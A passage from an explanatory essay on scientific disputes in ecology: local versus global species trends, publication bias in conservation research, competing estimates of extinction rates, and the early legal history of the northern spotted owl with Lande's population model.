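| West | G, H, I | C, G, H |

Each island has lost one species and gained one, so each still has three. But A, F and I are extinct, and the world total has fallen from nine to six. The islands have also become more alike, since C now grows on all of them. A botanist who only counted the species on each island would report no change.

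According to *Local-scale increase masks landscape-scale loss of species richness in managed Pannonian grasslands* (2025), the average plot in the Seewinkel grasslands of eastern Austria had 18.3 species in 2013 and 21 in 2024, while the total number of species recorded in the region did not change. The plots became more alike because common plants spread and scarcer ones declined. Any two plots shared 21% of their species at the start and 29% at the end, a change that could not be seen from the number of species in each plot.

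### The dispute over local diversity

A few months after Vellend's paper, Maria Dornelas and colleagues published a similar result in *Science*. They analysed 100 sets of repeated surveys, covering some 35,000 species of plants and animals, mostly in the sea. They had expected local losses of species to mirror the global loss, but found no local loss on average, although the mix of species at each place had changed a great deal.

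Gonzalez, Cardinale and colleagues (2016), in *Estimating local biodiversity change*, replied that neither dataset could support a global claim. Most of Vellend's plots were in Europe and the United States. Some temperate habitats had up to five times as many sites as their area warranted, while one tropical habitat had about a tenth of its share. The marine surveys came mainly from the North Atlantic. Vellend's data also included too few sites where forest had recently been cleared and too many where it was growing back.

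Gonzalez and colleagues found that Vellend's sites differed from a random sample by between 8 and 27 standard deviations, depending on the map they used. The sites were therefore unrepresentative, but the average could still be right, since plots in the tropics might have followed the same trend. Vellend had pointed out that the few studies from other continents leaned slightly towards increases, but so few studies are weak evidence about tropical forests.

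The critics also objected to the baselines. Suppose loggers reduce a forest from 30 plant species to 10, and a botanist starts counting the next year. If the forest has recovered to 25 species two decades later, the survey shows a 150% gain, although the forest has five fewer species than before the logging. Gonzalez and colleagues added that the longer studies tended to show losses.

Vellend, Dornelas and colleagues (2017) replied in *Estimates of local biodiversity change over time stand up to scrutiny* that the criticism of short studies came from two errors in the critics' simulations. They also reported that the link between longer studies and losses depended on unrealistic assumptions and one outlying data point. They thought leaving out recovering sites would create its own bias, because vegetation undergoes both disturbance and recovery. They agreed with the criticism about geography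 and had made the same point in the original papers.

The most important objection concerns land that people have converted to other uses. Vellend and colleagues left out plots that had become fields or houses, because they wanted to know whether the experiments applied to vegetation that was still there. The choice makes sense for that purpose, but it matters a great deal to anyone who reads the paper's title as a claim about land in general. If nine plots in ten gained 3% and the tenth became a maize field and lost half its species, the average would be a loss of 2.3%. The exclusion is stated in the paper's text but not in its title. The reviewer at *Nature* therefore had a fair point about how people might misread the result, though asking for a more exact title would have dealt with it.

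Land conversion can also raise the number of species, as Soulé had observed of city trees. Vellend and colleagues noted that 100 square metres of European forest hold 14 to 28 plant species, while a British garden of the same size has almost 100. The number of species in a plot is therefore at best a rough guide to what conservationists care about.

Later studies have used different methods. *The global human impact on biodiversity* (Keck, Peller and colleagues, 2025) compared places under human pressure with similar places without it, instead of comparing earlier and later dates. It drew on 2,133 publications about pollution, land-use change, climate change, invasive species and the exploitation of resources. The affected sites had about 17% fewer species on average, with a plausible range of 7% to 25%. Affected communities did not generally become more alike. They converged when researchers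 compared sites over large areas and diverged when the sites were close together, so what happened on the three imaginary islands is common but not universal.

Keck and colleagues compared damaged sites with undamaged ones. This avoids the problem of late baselines, but it assumes that the sites were alike to begin with, and fewer than 5% of the studies had measurements from before the damage. They also had to rely on papers about human impact, and a researcher who finds as many insects in a polluted stream as in a clean one may have trouble publishing the result.

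Results still depend heavily on where biologists look. *Habitat-specific trends in taxonomic, functional, and phylogenetic diversity in European plant communities*, published in May 2026, reports that the number of species in European plots rose by an average of 0.2% a year. At that rate, a plot with 20 species gains one in about 25 years. The researchers had expected stability or decline and wrote that they had to reject that hypothesis. For the tropics, Socolar, Mills and colleagues (2025) reached the conclusion stated in their title, *Tropical biodiversity loss from land-use change is severely underestimated by local-scale assessments*. The island example would lead us to expect this wherever each place has its own species.

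Most of these findings are compatible. Vegetation that people have left standing in Europe and North America has, on average, about as many plant species per plot as it used to, or slightly more. Places that people have cleared, polluted or overused tend to have fewer. There are too few repeated surveys from the tropics to estimate the worldwide average. The dispute improved understanding of these trends, but only because the paper that *Nature* rejected came out elsewhere.

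### Whether good news gets harsher reviews

Kareiva, by then a central figure in the dispute over human-centred conservation, made a much broader charge. He told *Issues in Science and Technology* that in thirty years as an editor he had never seen reviewers criticize a paper that "confirms doom", while any article reporting that things were not so bad "gets hammered". His example was a paper submitted to *Ecology* in the 1990s, which found that certain migratory warblers were not declining. He said reviewers attacked it viciously because they feared it would weaken efforts to save tropical forests.

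If he is right, even a modest double standard could mislead readers. Imagine many studies of bird populations that are in fact stable. Each study estimates the yearly trend with a typical error of 2.5 percentage points, so by chance half of them show a decline and half an increase. If journals accept 80% of the declines and 50% of the increases, the average published trend is

$$-0.8 \times 2.5 \times \frac{0.8 - 0.5}{0.8 + 0.5} \approx -0.46$$

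percentage points a year, where 0.8 × 2.5 is the average size of an error in either direction. Over thirty years, that adds up to a decline of about 13% in birds that have not declined at all. Every one of the published studies could be honest and competent.

Kareiva's evidence is his own memory of reviews that outsiders can't read, and he had a stake in the argument. "Never" is also too strong, since critics have often attacked alarming estimates of global extinction rates. But an editor sees far more reviews than most scientists do, and Marvier described the same pattern from her own experience as an editor.

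The plant surveys offer a partial check. Vellend and colleagues took nearly all their data from published papers, and large increases were almost twice as common in them as large decreases. That would be surprising if reviewers had been blocking most good news. But a resurvey of one Swedish wood doesn't contradict any campaign, so reviewers would have had little reason to object. Any such pressure probably falls on papers that make a general claim, but it has not been strong enough to keep such papers out of *Science* and the *Proceedings*.

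A proper test would be to send reviewers two versions of a manuscript that differ only in whether the bird population increases or decreases. If reviewers rated the methods lower when the population increased, that would be evidence of the bias Kareiva claims.

It is hard to show that bias lies behind any particular review without such a test. In *The conundrum of agenda-driven science in conservation*, Peery, Jones and colleagues (2019) define agenda-driven science as deliberately breaking professional norms to promote an outcome. Their warning signs include selective use of data, undisclosed involvement in lawsuits and pressure on other scientists to retract papers. They admit that each sign can have an innocent explanation (a poor analysis that favours conservation, for example, may just be a mistake), so they suggest looking for repeated patterns. Several of them were in a dispute with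 other scientists over owls and forest fires, which gives them direct experience of the problem but also means they are not neutral.

Interests other than protecting nature can distort ecology too. Peery and colleagues describe pressure against findings that support conservation. In 2006 a study led by Daniel Donato found that logging after a wildfire hindered the forest's regrowth, and his senior colleagues tried to suppress it.

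The mission can also favour good news, because conservationists need successes to show their donors. In an editorial in *Conservation Biology*, Redford (2012) warned that these success stories are partly the work of publicity staff, and that some would not hold up under careful scrutiny. If both tendencies exist, readers will hear too much about both declining species and successful rescues.

### Faults that other sciences share

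Ecologists have ordinary reasons to publish misleading results, whatever they think about conservation. Clear results are easier to publish than unclear ones, and careers depend on publications. In a 2018 survey of 807 ecologists and evolutionary biologists by Hannah Fraser and colleagues, 64% said they had at least once left out results because they were not statistically significant, 42% said they had collected more data after checking whether their results were significant, and 51% said they had presented an unexpected finding as though they had predicted it. The rates were similar to those in psychology, a field without a comparable mission.

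*The Statistics Wars and Intellectual Conflicts of Interest* (2021), an editorial in *Conservation Biology*, explains why these habits matter. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate keeps that rate only if the researcher runs it once, as planned. A researcher who runs ten independent tests on data that contain no real effect has a 40% chance ($1 - 0.95^{10}$) of finding at least one "significant" result. If the researcher reports only that one, readers can't tell that it was probably luck. Switching to other statistical methods doesn't solve the problem, because researchers can search the data with those too.

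In 2023 Yefeng Yang and colleagues examined 87 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many others) in ecology and evolutionary biology. Small studies tended to report larger effects than big ones, a sign that small studies with weak results had gone unpublished. After the researchers corrected for this, two-thirds of the pooled averages that had been statistically significant no longer were.

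These findings show that ecology has a serious publication problem, but not that the mission causes it. The habits in Fraser's survey favour striking results of every kind, and a large increase in warblers is as striking as a large decrease. Bias from the mission would lead researchers to treat increases and decreases differently, and neither study was designed to measure that. The mission could still make the problem worse, because a biologist choosing among ten analyses may find the one that shows a decline more convincing.

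Medicine combines a mission with high scientific standards, as Gregory and colleagues note, but doctors needed more than trust in one another's good intentions to achieve them. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish clinical trials that researchers had not registered in advance, because people who wanted a drug to work had been reporting trials selectively.

### Remedies

Preregistration applies the same rule to other research. Before collecting data, researchers publish their hypothesis, their planned analysis and when they will stop, so that readers can see any later change. A stricter form, the registered report, would also address Kareiva's complaint, because reviewers judge the question and methods before anyone has results and so can't be harder on good news. The journal agrees in advance to publish whatever the researchers find.

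The best evidence that registered reports reduce publication bias comes from psychology. In 2021 Anne Scheel and colleagues found that the first hypothesis was supported in 96% of ordinary papers but only 44% of registered reports. Some of that gap may arise because researchers choose registered reports for riskier ideas, but it seems too large for that to be the whole explanation. Registered reports suit planned experiments better than analyses of old survey data, because an ecologist who has worked with a data set for years already knows roughly what is in it.

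Like Garrard and colleagues, Peery and colleagues want scientists to disclose their values and the field to include a wider range of values. They also want scientists to disclose any work for people involved in lawsuits. Disclosure takes little effort, but readers still have to guess how much to discount a result.

Systematic reviews make selective citation harder because the reviewers set their search terms and inclusion rules at the start, then include every study that meets them. Vellend and colleagues worked in much the same way. Their search returned 5,247 papers, and together with the references in the most promising ones it yielded 148 that met their criteria. But a systematic review can't include surveys that nobody carried out or results that were never published. The lack of surveys is why such a thorough search still found so little from the tropics.

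The Conservation Evidence project, launched by William Sutherland in 2004 and now based at the University of Cambridge, applies the idea to practical work. Its staff summarize tests of conservation measures, including measures that failed, so that a manager can look up whether nest boxes or fences have helped a similar species elsewhere. In a 2015 study, Jessica Walsh and colleagues gave 92 conservation managers a summary of the evidence on 28 ways to protect birds from predators. On average, the managers changed their minds about how likely they were to use 46% of them, moving towards the ones that worked. The most experienced managers changed least, although they had known no more about the evidence beforehand. The study recorded only what managers intended to do, so it can't show whether they did it or whether more birds survived.

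## How fast species are going extinct, and who disputes the numbers

In 1979 the British environmentalist Norman Myers suggested that the world might soon be losing 40,000 species a year. Biologists have confirmed about 900 extinctions since 1500, fewer than two a year. Myers was guessing about all species, most of which nobody has named, while the 900 were known well enough for people to notice when they disappeared. Most disputes about extinction rates concern how to use the confirmed extinctions to estimate losses among all other species.

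### Estimating extinctions from lost habitat

Larger areas hold more species. Ecologists usually describe this species-area relationship as

$$S = cA^z,$$

where $S$ is the number of species, $A$ is the area, $c$ depends on the region and the kind of organism, and $z$ sets how quickly the number of species rises with area. Counts on islands tend to give a $z$ of about 0.25, and counts within one continuous forest about 0.15. To predict extinctions, ecologists run the formula backwards. If clearing shrinks a forest from $A_0$ to $A_1$, then $c$ cancels out, and the share of species lost is

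$$1 - \left(\frac{A_1}{A_0}\right)^z.$$

Losing 90% of a forest is predicted to eliminate 44% of its species if $z$ is 0.25, and 29% if $z$ is 0.15. For the loss of half the forest, the predictions are 16% and 10%, respectively.

The formula gives no dates, so the losses could take a year or several centuries. It treats cleared land as being as uninhabitable as sea, although some forest species manage well in coffee plantations or regrowth. It also ignores every cause of extinction except habitat loss, so it would not have predicted the threat that rats posed to the South Island saddleback. It predicts global extinctions only for endemic species, because a bird that also lives elsewhere will survive the clearing.

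### Estimating extinctions from the record

The alternative is to count the species known to have died out and divide by the number of species watched and the years of watching:

$$\text{rate} = 10^6 \times \frac{\text{extinctions}}{\text{species} \times \text{years}}.$$

Extinction rates can be expressed in extinctions per million species-years. At a rate of 1, a group of a million species would lose one a year. Birds and mammals are the best-known groups. The Royal Society's *Past and future decline and extinction of species* lists 181 birds and 113 mammals as known or presumed extinct since 1500. The two groups have about 16,900 species, so their combined rate over 500 years is about 35.

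Biologists compare this with the background rate, the rate before human influence, which they estimate from fossils. *Potential plant extinctions with the loss of the Pleistocene mammoth steppe* puts it at 0.1 to 1, and some studies of mammals use 2. Birds and mammals have therefore died out 17 to 350 times faster than normal.

Counting extinctions misses any species that died out before a biologist described it, and most of those that nobody has checked on since they were described. It is also slow, because biologists may search for decades before they declare a species extinct. Neither method detects species becoming rare without disappearing, or measures changes in the number of species in one place, which can stay level while the world total falls.

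### The first forecasts

Myers based his figure of 40,000 extinctions a year on an assumption, not on either method. In *The Sinking Ark* he asked readers to suppose that clearing and other damage, mainly in tropical forests, would eliminate a million species in the last 25 years of the century, which works out to 40,000 a year.

Thomas Lovejoy, then a biologist at the World Wildlife Fund, made a more detailed forecast for the 1980 *Global 2000 Report*, which President Carter had commissioned. He projected that 15% to 20% of all species could be gone by 2000. Lovejoy assumed that very rapid clearing would remove half to two-thirds of Latin America's tropical forest by then, and that a half-cleared forest would lose about a third of its species. The species-area formula with a $z$ of 0.25 gives about half that loss.

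Edward O. Wilson showed the whole calculation in *The Diversity of Life* (1992). He assumed that tropical forests held 10 million species and were shrinking by 1.8% a year, and he chose a low $z$ of 0.15. The yearly loss is then

$$1 - (1 - 0.018)^{0.15} \approx 0.27\%,$$

or 27,000 species. Wilson meant species that were doomed, which might take years to die out. He considered the figure cautious, since it left out hunting and introduced species. But the 10 million was a guess about mostly undiscovered insects, and if the true number were 3 million, the same calculation would give about 8,000.

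### Simon and Lomborg

The economist Julian Simon and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky attacked these forecasts in 1984. They pointed out that Myers's own book put known extinctions at about one every four years between 1600 and 1900, and about one a year after that. No one had observed anything that connected one a year with 40,000 a year. They thought that people who wanted governments to restrict farming and logging, often in poor countries, should give the public some evidence that the losses were happening.

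Bjørn Lomborg, a Danish political scientist who taught statistics, developed the argument in *The Skeptical Environmentalist* (2001). He traced the figure of 40,000 through two decades of articles and speeches back to Myers's supposition. He also checked the species-area formula against places that had already lost most of their forest. Puerto Rico had lost about 99% of its original forest. With $z$ at 0.25, the formula predicted that 68% of its species would die out, but only seven of its 60 bird species had. People had cleared around 90% of Brazil's Atlantic forest, but zoologists could not confirm the extinction of any animal species there. Lomborg preferred an estimate that the world would lose 0.7% of its species in fifty years, which he called a problem but not a catastrophe.

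Ecologists answered some of these objections well. In Puerto Rico, coffee plantations and regrowth sheltered many birds, so the island lost much less bird habitat than original forest. In Brazil, Thomas Brooks and Andrew Balmford found in 1996 that the number of endemic birds in danger was close to the number the formula predicted would die out, which suggested that the extinctions were still to come. Stuart Pimm and Robert Askins examined eastern North America, where settlers cleared about half of the forest and few birds disappeared. Only 28 of the forest birds were endemic to the region. The formula predicts that 16% of them, or four or five, should have died out, and four did. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because hunters killed enormous numbers of one of the four, the passenger pigeon.

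Other replies were weaker. Lovejoy conceded in *Scientific American* in 2002 that Myers had not explained how he reached his estimate, but credited him with being the first to say that the number was large. That credit was generous, since people had quoted the estimate as a finding for twenty years. In January 2003 a Danish committee on research misconduct ruled that Lomborg's book was scientifically dishonest, though it did not find that he had meant to mislead. That December the science ministry found serious faults in the ruling, and the committee dropped the case.

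Simon and Lomborg were right about the early forecasts. Extinctions by 2000 were far below Lovejoy's 15%, partly because people cleared tropical forests more slowly than he expected. Later findings also contradicted one of Wilson's best-known examples. He described Centinela, a ridge in Ecuador where clearing was said to have destroyed about ninety plant species that grew nowhere else. In 2024 Dawson White and colleagues reported that botanists had since found nearly all of them elsewhere.

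But Simon treated the shortage of recorded extinctions as a sign that there were few, although hardly anyone was checking on most species. Lomborg's example of the Atlantic forest is also weaker now. Two of its birds, the cryptic treehunter and the Alagoas foliage-gleaner, were last seen in 2007 and 2011 and are now officially extinct. Lomborg's own estimate, a loss of 0.7% of species in fifty years, is equal to 140 extinctions per million species-years, four times the rate for birds and mammals since 1500. He disagreed with the biologists largely about whether such a rate is a catastrophe, which is partly a question of values.

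### He and Hubbell's challenge to the formula

Fangliang He and Stephen Hubbell, two ecologists who did not object to conservation, made a more technical criticism in *Species–area relationships always overestimate extinction rates from habitat loss*, published in *Nature* in May 2011.

Ecologists build a species-area curve by enlarging a plot and counting each species when they find its first member. But clearing land wipes out a species only when it removes the last member, which takes more land. Suppose five trees of one species stand at random points along a strip of forest. On average, someone walking in from one end will meet the first tree after a sixth of the strip, while a logger starting from the same end will not reach the last one until five-sixths of the way along. With $N$ trees, the average distances are $1/(N+1)$ and $N/(N+1)$ of the strip, which are equal only when $N = 1$.

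He and Hubbell therefore used the endemics-area curve, which shows how many species live only inside an area of a given size and would vanish at once if someone cleared it. They compared it with the usual curve, using maps of every tree in large forest plots and the ranges of perching birds in the United States. The usual method overestimated immediate extinctions, in some cases by more than 160%. If the overestimate were 160%, a forecast loss of 44% should have been about 17%.

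He and Hubbell also thought that much of the "extinction debt" was an illusion. Ecologists use this term for species that survive habitat clearing but are bound to die out later, and they had often cited the debt to explain why predicted extinctions had not happened. The two added that their result should not make anyone complacent about habitat loss.

An imaginary island shows where the two curves diverge. Its coast is divided into ten equal stretches, and each of ten plant species grows on a different pair of neighbouring stretches. A botanist who surveys five stretches in a row will find six species, so the species-area curve predicts that losing half the coast will eliminate four. That is correct if builders take five stretches in a row. If they take every other stretch, all ten species survive, at least for now, and the prediction is four too high. The number of species lost is the original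 total minus the number on the remaining land, so the curve is wrong when that land has more or fewer species than a compact plot of the same size.

Henrique Pereira and colleagues made this objection in *Nature* in 2012. They argued that the usual curve works well if clearing moves inwards from the edges and leaves one block in the middle. In 2013, Jacob Axelsen and colleagues disputed the mathematics behind the word "always" in the journal *Ecology*. The first tree is nearly always closer than the last, but that doesn't mean the usual method must overestimate extinctions, as the example of the builders who take five stretches in a row shows.

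Brooks had replied within weeks of the original paper that a forecast should also count species that survive the clearing in populations too small to last. On the island where alternate stretches are built over, every plant species has lost half its range, and a few bad years could wipe some of them out. Chris Thomas and Mark Williamson defended the 2004 forecasts of extinction from climate change, which Thomas had led. Those forecasts were based on the shrinking ranges of individual species, so He and Hubbell's criticism of plot counts did not obviously apply.

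He and Hubbell answered their critics in 2012 and again in 2013, and maintained that the $z$ ecologists measure by adding area should not be used to estimate extinctions when area is lost. They seem right that the usual curve predicts immediate losses poorly. Their complaint about extinction debt is also sound, because if ecologists can describe every missing extinction as one that hasn't happened yet, no observation could count against the formula. The critics are right that "always" was too strong and that later losses matter too. In any case, an error by a factor of 2.6 is modest compared with the uncertainty about how many species there are.

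### Extinct genera, and when they died out

The recent argument is mostly about recorded extinctions. In *Mutilation of the tree of life via mass extinction of animal genera*, Ceballos and Ehrlich (2023) found that 73 of about 5,400 genera (groups of related species) of mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians had disappeared since 1500. Fossil mammals suggest a background rate of 0.75 extinctions per 10,000 genera per century, or about two over the whole period. The actual losses were about 35 times higher.

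Ceballos and Ehrlich also calculated that the rate would reach 354 times the background if every genus now in danger died out by 2100. That figure counts 425 genera as lost since 1800, although 370 of them are still alive. Like Myers's million, it is a supposition, but they say so plainly and worked from a list of named animals. They concluded that a sixth mass extinction was "rapidly accelerating" and threatened civilization, and called for unprecedented political and economic efforts.

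Wiens and Saban (2025), in *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*, repeated the count for all plants and animals using the Red List, the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) record of how close each species is to extinction. They found 102 extinct genera, or 0.45% of the 22,760 with at least one assessed species. Of these 102, 58 were birds or mammals. Only four of the thousands of ray-finned fish genera had gone extinct. Most of the extinct genera (76%) had lived only on islands, which hold about a fifth of all plant and animal species.

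The decades in which the most genera were lost were the 1870s, 1890s and 1900s. Wiens and Saban say that Ceballos and Ehrlich saw acceleration because they looked at the running total, which can only rise. Their criticism seems fair for the past century. Over a longer period, though, the rate did rise. Ceballos and Ehrlich's list has 18 genera lost in the three centuries before 1800 and 55 in the 222 years after.

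The claim of a slowdown has weaknesses too. Wiens and Saban started their trend line at the peak, and a line that starts at the highest point will usually slope down. Biologists are also slow to declare recent extinctions. Another 37 genera are listed as "possibly extinct", and losses among those were fastest in the 1960s. When Wiens and Saban added these 37 to the genera already declared extinct, the same three decades still had the most extinctions. They think conservation explains part of the decline, and that many of the most vulnerable island animals had already died out.

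Saban and Wiens then did the same for 912 extinct species, as Stolte (2025) describes in *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows*, a University of Arizona release. Extinctions of plants, arthropods (insects, spiders and their relatives) and land vertebrates peaked about a century ago. Most of the lost species lived on islands, where introduced animals such as rats, pigs and goats were the most common cause of extinction. Most species now in danger live on continents and are losing their habitat. Past extinctions are therefore a poor guide to which species will die out next, and predictions based on them could be too high or too low.

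In Science News's *A sixth mass extinction?*, Ceballos and Ehrlich said that the new count misses the bigger picture. Ehrlich said that counting extinct species meant little if every insect species survived only as one small population. Mongabay's *A slowdown, not salvation* (2025) likewise reports that wildlife is growing scarcer even as recorded extinctions slow, and the Living Planet Index tries to track that kind of loss. This is a good point, but it changes the subject, since Ceballos and Ehrlich's own paper had counted extinct genera. In emails to CNN, which KVIA published, they also said that the trends affected all organisms, including microbes. Their study covered only land vertebrates, and nobody has a record of microbe extinctions.

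### The species nobody has assessed

Robert Cowie, a snail specialist at the University of Hawaii, and two French colleagues had already raised a more serious objection. They argued in *The Sixth Mass Extinction* (Cowie, Bouchet and Fontaine, 2022) that the Red List omits most extinctions, because assessors have covered almost all birds and mammals but very few invertebrates. They estimated what share of molluscs had died out, including species the list had missed, and applied that share to all two million named species. They concluded that 7.5% to 13% of named species, or 150,000 to 260,000, had gone extinct since about 1500, compared with the 882 extinctions then on the Red List.

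In 2025, Wiens and Saban questioned the idea of a sixth mass extinction in *Trends in Ecology & Evolution*. Cowie and his colleagues replied that Wiens and Saban had used the wrong denominator. Dividing known extinctions by all named species assumes that every species nobody has checked is still alive. The choice of denominator changes the extinction rate enormously, as the rates below show. The last column gives the time $t$ it would take to lose 75% of species if the yearly extinction rate per species, $r$, stayed the same, calculated as $t = \ln 4 / r$.

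| Basis of the estimate | Extinct since 1500 | Out of | Rate per million species-years | Years to lose 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded extinctions, all named species | 912 | 2 million | 0.9 | 1.5 million |
| Recorded extinctions, assessed species only | 912 | 163,000 | 11 | 124,000 |
| Birds and mammals | 294 | 16,900 | 35 | 40,000 |
| Extrapolation from molluscs | 150,000–260,000 | 2 million | 150–260 | 5,300–9,200 |

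A rate of 0.9 falls within the background range, and a few sceptics have used that calculation to deny that anything unusual is happening. Cowie and colleagues are right that the calculation is indefensible, but their own estimate errs in the opposite direction because it extrapolates from molluscs, which have suffered more than most groups. In Wiens and Saban's data, 0.77% of assessed mollusc genera were extinct, against 0.16% of insect genera, and insects make up about half of all known species. Cowie and colleagues describe their extrapolation as bold, but *Potential plant extinctions* gives 150 to 260 as the extinction rate of the past 500 years without mentioning snails. Myers's guess also soon lost its caveat when it was repeated.

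In their study of genera, Wiens and Saban divided by the number of assessed genera, so the objection does not apply there. Their data are still incomplete, however, because only 3% of insect genera have been assessed. If the rest have fared the same, about 139 more genera have died out unnoticed. Wiens and Saban suspect that the true number is lower, because assessors seem to have sought out extinct insects. In 32 insect genera, the only species on the Red List is extinct, although others in the genus are alive. Their argument is reasonable, but it covers only named insects. The best estimate for all species is probably well above 1 and below 150, and nobody can responsibly give a much narrower range.

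### Whether doubts help the wrong people

In their letter, Cowie and his colleagues also objected that playing down the mass extinction supports "those who would happily allow it to happen", according to The Spectator Australia's *Is the ‘sixth mass extinction’ a myth?* (2025). They had made a similar remark in their 2022 review about people who play into the hands of those who want to do nothing. The review also distinguished scepticism, which it called a genuine part of science, from denial, which it defined as plain disbelief in the weight of evidence. Wiens and Saban had analysed data and published in scientific journals, so by that definition they were sceptics.

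Their reply was *Proponents of the Sixth Mass Extinction admit it is unsupported* (2025). The Spectator Australia quotes them as writing that "Science that cannot be scrutinized is not science at all." The title goes too far, because Cowie and colleagues had accepted that a loss of 75% of species has not happened yet, but they believe that such a loss has begun.

The reviewer at *Nature* had a similar worry about misuse, fearing what reporters would make of Vellend's plant surveys. Such fears had some basis, since the magazine did use the quarrel to ask whether activists were taking over scientific institutions. But the columnist's main evidence was Cowie's letter, with its remark about helping the wrong people. Wiens and Saban's numbers alone would have made a less interesting column, because Wiens and Saban say that biodiversity loss is severe. Whether a result helps an opponent also has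 no bearing on whether it is true.

Wiens and Saban write that living things have inherent value and that driving a species to extinction is wrong, which is close to Soulé's 1985 claim. Their case for conservation doesn't depend on a threat to civilization. On their view, the loss of a snail species on one island matters even if no one would ever notice.

### The coming rate

Wiens told Science News that the world could still lose 30% or 40% of its species to climate change in the next hundred years, a larger loss than someone who read only the headlines about him would probably expect. That would be 3,000 to 4,000 extinctions per million species-years, about a hundred times the rate for birds and mammals since 1500 and higher than Wilson's forecast, which works out at 2,700.

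Simon's complaint about Myers applies here as well. Saban and Wiens found no sign that climate change had increased extinctions over the past 200 years, so the forecast must rest on models and on studies of species retreating from the warmest parts of their ranges. These are much better evidence than a supposition, but their estimates differ. Mark Urban pooled 485 studies in 2024 and estimated that about 5% of species would be at risk if the world warms by 2.7°C, roughly the warming expected under present policies. His estimate reached 30% only with warming of more than 5°C.

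Habitat loss is easier to observe than future warming, but estimating extinctions from it requires the species-area formula or something like it. Researchers could learn more by choosing a random sample of insect and plant species, including obscure ones, and looking for them again every ten years. That would also show how misleading the Red List is.

### Whether "mass extinction" is the right name

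Most palaeontologists recognise five mass extinctions in the fossil record. A common definition requires the loss of at least 75% of species in a geologically short time. Both sides agree that present losses are far below that threshold. Cowie told AFP, in *Scientists warn entire branch* (2023), that the definition was "arbitrary", but that a mass extinction will happen if species go on disappearing at the current rate. That is correct, but it would take thousands of years or more at any of the rates in the table, and nobody expects the rate to stay the same for that long. Cowie and colleagues also cite counts of past mass extinctions that range from two to 61, depending on the definition.

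Ceballos called the disagreement semantic, and he is largely right. Some researchers prefer to compare how fast different upheavals degrade life. A University of Leicester study published on December 2, 2026, compared human impacts with 31 earlier upheavals and found that only the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs had degraded life faster, according to ECOticias' *Human impacts on life now look like those of asteroid strikes* (2026).

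Anthropology & Primatology's *Humans rank 2nd of 31 episodes for speed of biosphere loss* (2026) explains that extinction rates are hard to compare because they depend on the length of time over which losses are averaged. About 95% of species died out at the end of the Permian period, 252 million years ago. The Leicester study spreads those losses over 60,000 years, which gives only about 15 extinctions per million species-years, and it puts the current rate above 100. On these figures, species died out more slowly in the worst known extinction than they do now. But the 60,000-year estimate could be wrong by 48,000 years either way. If the losses took 12,000 years, the rate was about 79, and if most of them came in a single century, it was far higher. Wiens and Saban make the same objection to comparing five centuries of records with millions of years of fossils, because a short period can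 catch a burst of losses that a long average would smooth out.

The name matters mainly because of how people respond to it. *Don't Forget the Past!* recommends comparisons with past mass extinctions as a dramatic way to show the public the scale of the problem. Saban told Stolte that comparing the present to an asteroid strike makes the problem seem insurmountable, and the ecologist Leah Gerber warned in Science News that scientists could lose their credibility through overstatement. An experiment like those on Dr Wilson could test all three claims about audiences.

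Whether current losses are called a mass extinction has little bearing on decisions about particular species. In November 2025, Wiens worked with the Center for Biological Diversity on a petition to list Yarrow's spiny lizard, in the Mule Mountains of Arizona, as endangered. The Endangered Species Act gives five grounds for listing an animal, and none depends on whether a mass extinction is under way.

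## The northern spotted owl in court and in Congress

Biologists who studied the northern spotted owl had to answer questions about their work under oath, which people who forecast worldwide extinctions seldom have to do. The owl lives in the conifer forests of Washington, Oregon and northern California, mostly among large old trees that were also valuable timber. From the late 1980s, lawyers for environmental groups, the timber industry and the government argued in court about the owl's biology.

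Much of the case's history comes from people who took part in it. *Of Spotted Owls, Old Growth, and New Policies* (Marcot and Thomas, 1997) gives a detailed chronology, and its second author, Jack Ward Thomas, led the committee whose plan was at the centre of the dispute. The dates and votes they report are easy to check, but their favourable view of the committee's work calls for some caution.

### From field studies to a listing

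Biologists knew little about the owl until the 1970s, when Eric Forsman in Oregon and Gordon Gould in California published the first thorough studies. They found it mostly in old forest, which was disappearing. Noon and McKelvey (1996) report in *Management of the Spotted Owl* that loggers had felled almost all the old forest on private land by 1950. The 10% to 15% that remained was nearly all on public land, where loggers went on to cut 28,000 to 40,000 hectares a year.

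The owl was an unusual candidate for protection because thousands remained. Biologists therefore had to show that the population was shrinking, which takes more than a single count. *History of Demographic Studies in the Management of the Northern Spotted Owl* (Gutiérrez, Forsman and colleagues, 1996) describes how five research teams began coordinated studies between 1985 and 1987. They put bands on the owls' legs and looked for the same birds each year. Spotted owls stay on their territories and answer people who imitate their call, which made this easier. By 1993 researchers had banded more than 7,000 owls.

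In 1987 the Fish and Wildlife Service turned down a petition to list the owl under the Endangered Species Act. Environmental groups sued, and in 1988 Judge Thomas Zilly ruled that the refusal was "arbitrary and capricious", the legal term for a decision without a reasoned basis. The Service's own specialist, Mark Shaffer, had concluded that the owl was heading for extinction, and outside reviewers, including Soulé, agreed with him. The Service had cited the ecologist Mark Boyce as more optimistic, but Boyce replied that it had misread him.

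Zilly ruled that officials could not dismiss all the expert opinion before them without a credible explanation of their own. He did not rule that the owl was in danger. The Service reconsidered and listed the owl as threatened in June 1990, on the grounds that its habitat was shrinking, its numbers appeared to be falling, and existing rules did not protect it.

### Lande's model

Environmental groups drew on the work of Russell Lande, a theoretical biologist who published a model of the owl's population in 1988. The model combines births and deaths into a yearly growth rate, $\lambda$. A rate of 1 means the population is stable, and a lower rate means it is declining.

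A simple version counts only adult females. Suppose a fraction $s$ of them survive each year and each raises $b$ daughters. A daughter becomes an adult after two years, and her chances of surviving those years are $s_0$ and $s_1$. Next year's adults are the survivors among this year's adults, plus the surviving daughters born last year:

$$N_{t+1} = sN_t + b s_0 s_1 N_{t-1}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \lambda = \frac{s + \sqrt{s^2 + 4 b s_0 s_1}}{2}.$$

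Lande estimated that each year 94.2% of adults survived and each female raised an average of 0.24 daughters. He also estimated that 10.8% of young owls survived their first year, and that 71% of those survived their second. These figures give a $\lambda$ of 0.96, a decline of about 4% a year. But his standard error was about 0.03, so the data were also compatible with a stable population.

The population's growth rate, $\lambda$, depends mostly on adult survival. If adult survival drops from 94.2% to 90%, $\lambda$ falls to 0.92. Doubling first-year survival raises $\lambda$ only to 0.98, and a stable population would need 34% of young owls to survive their first year.

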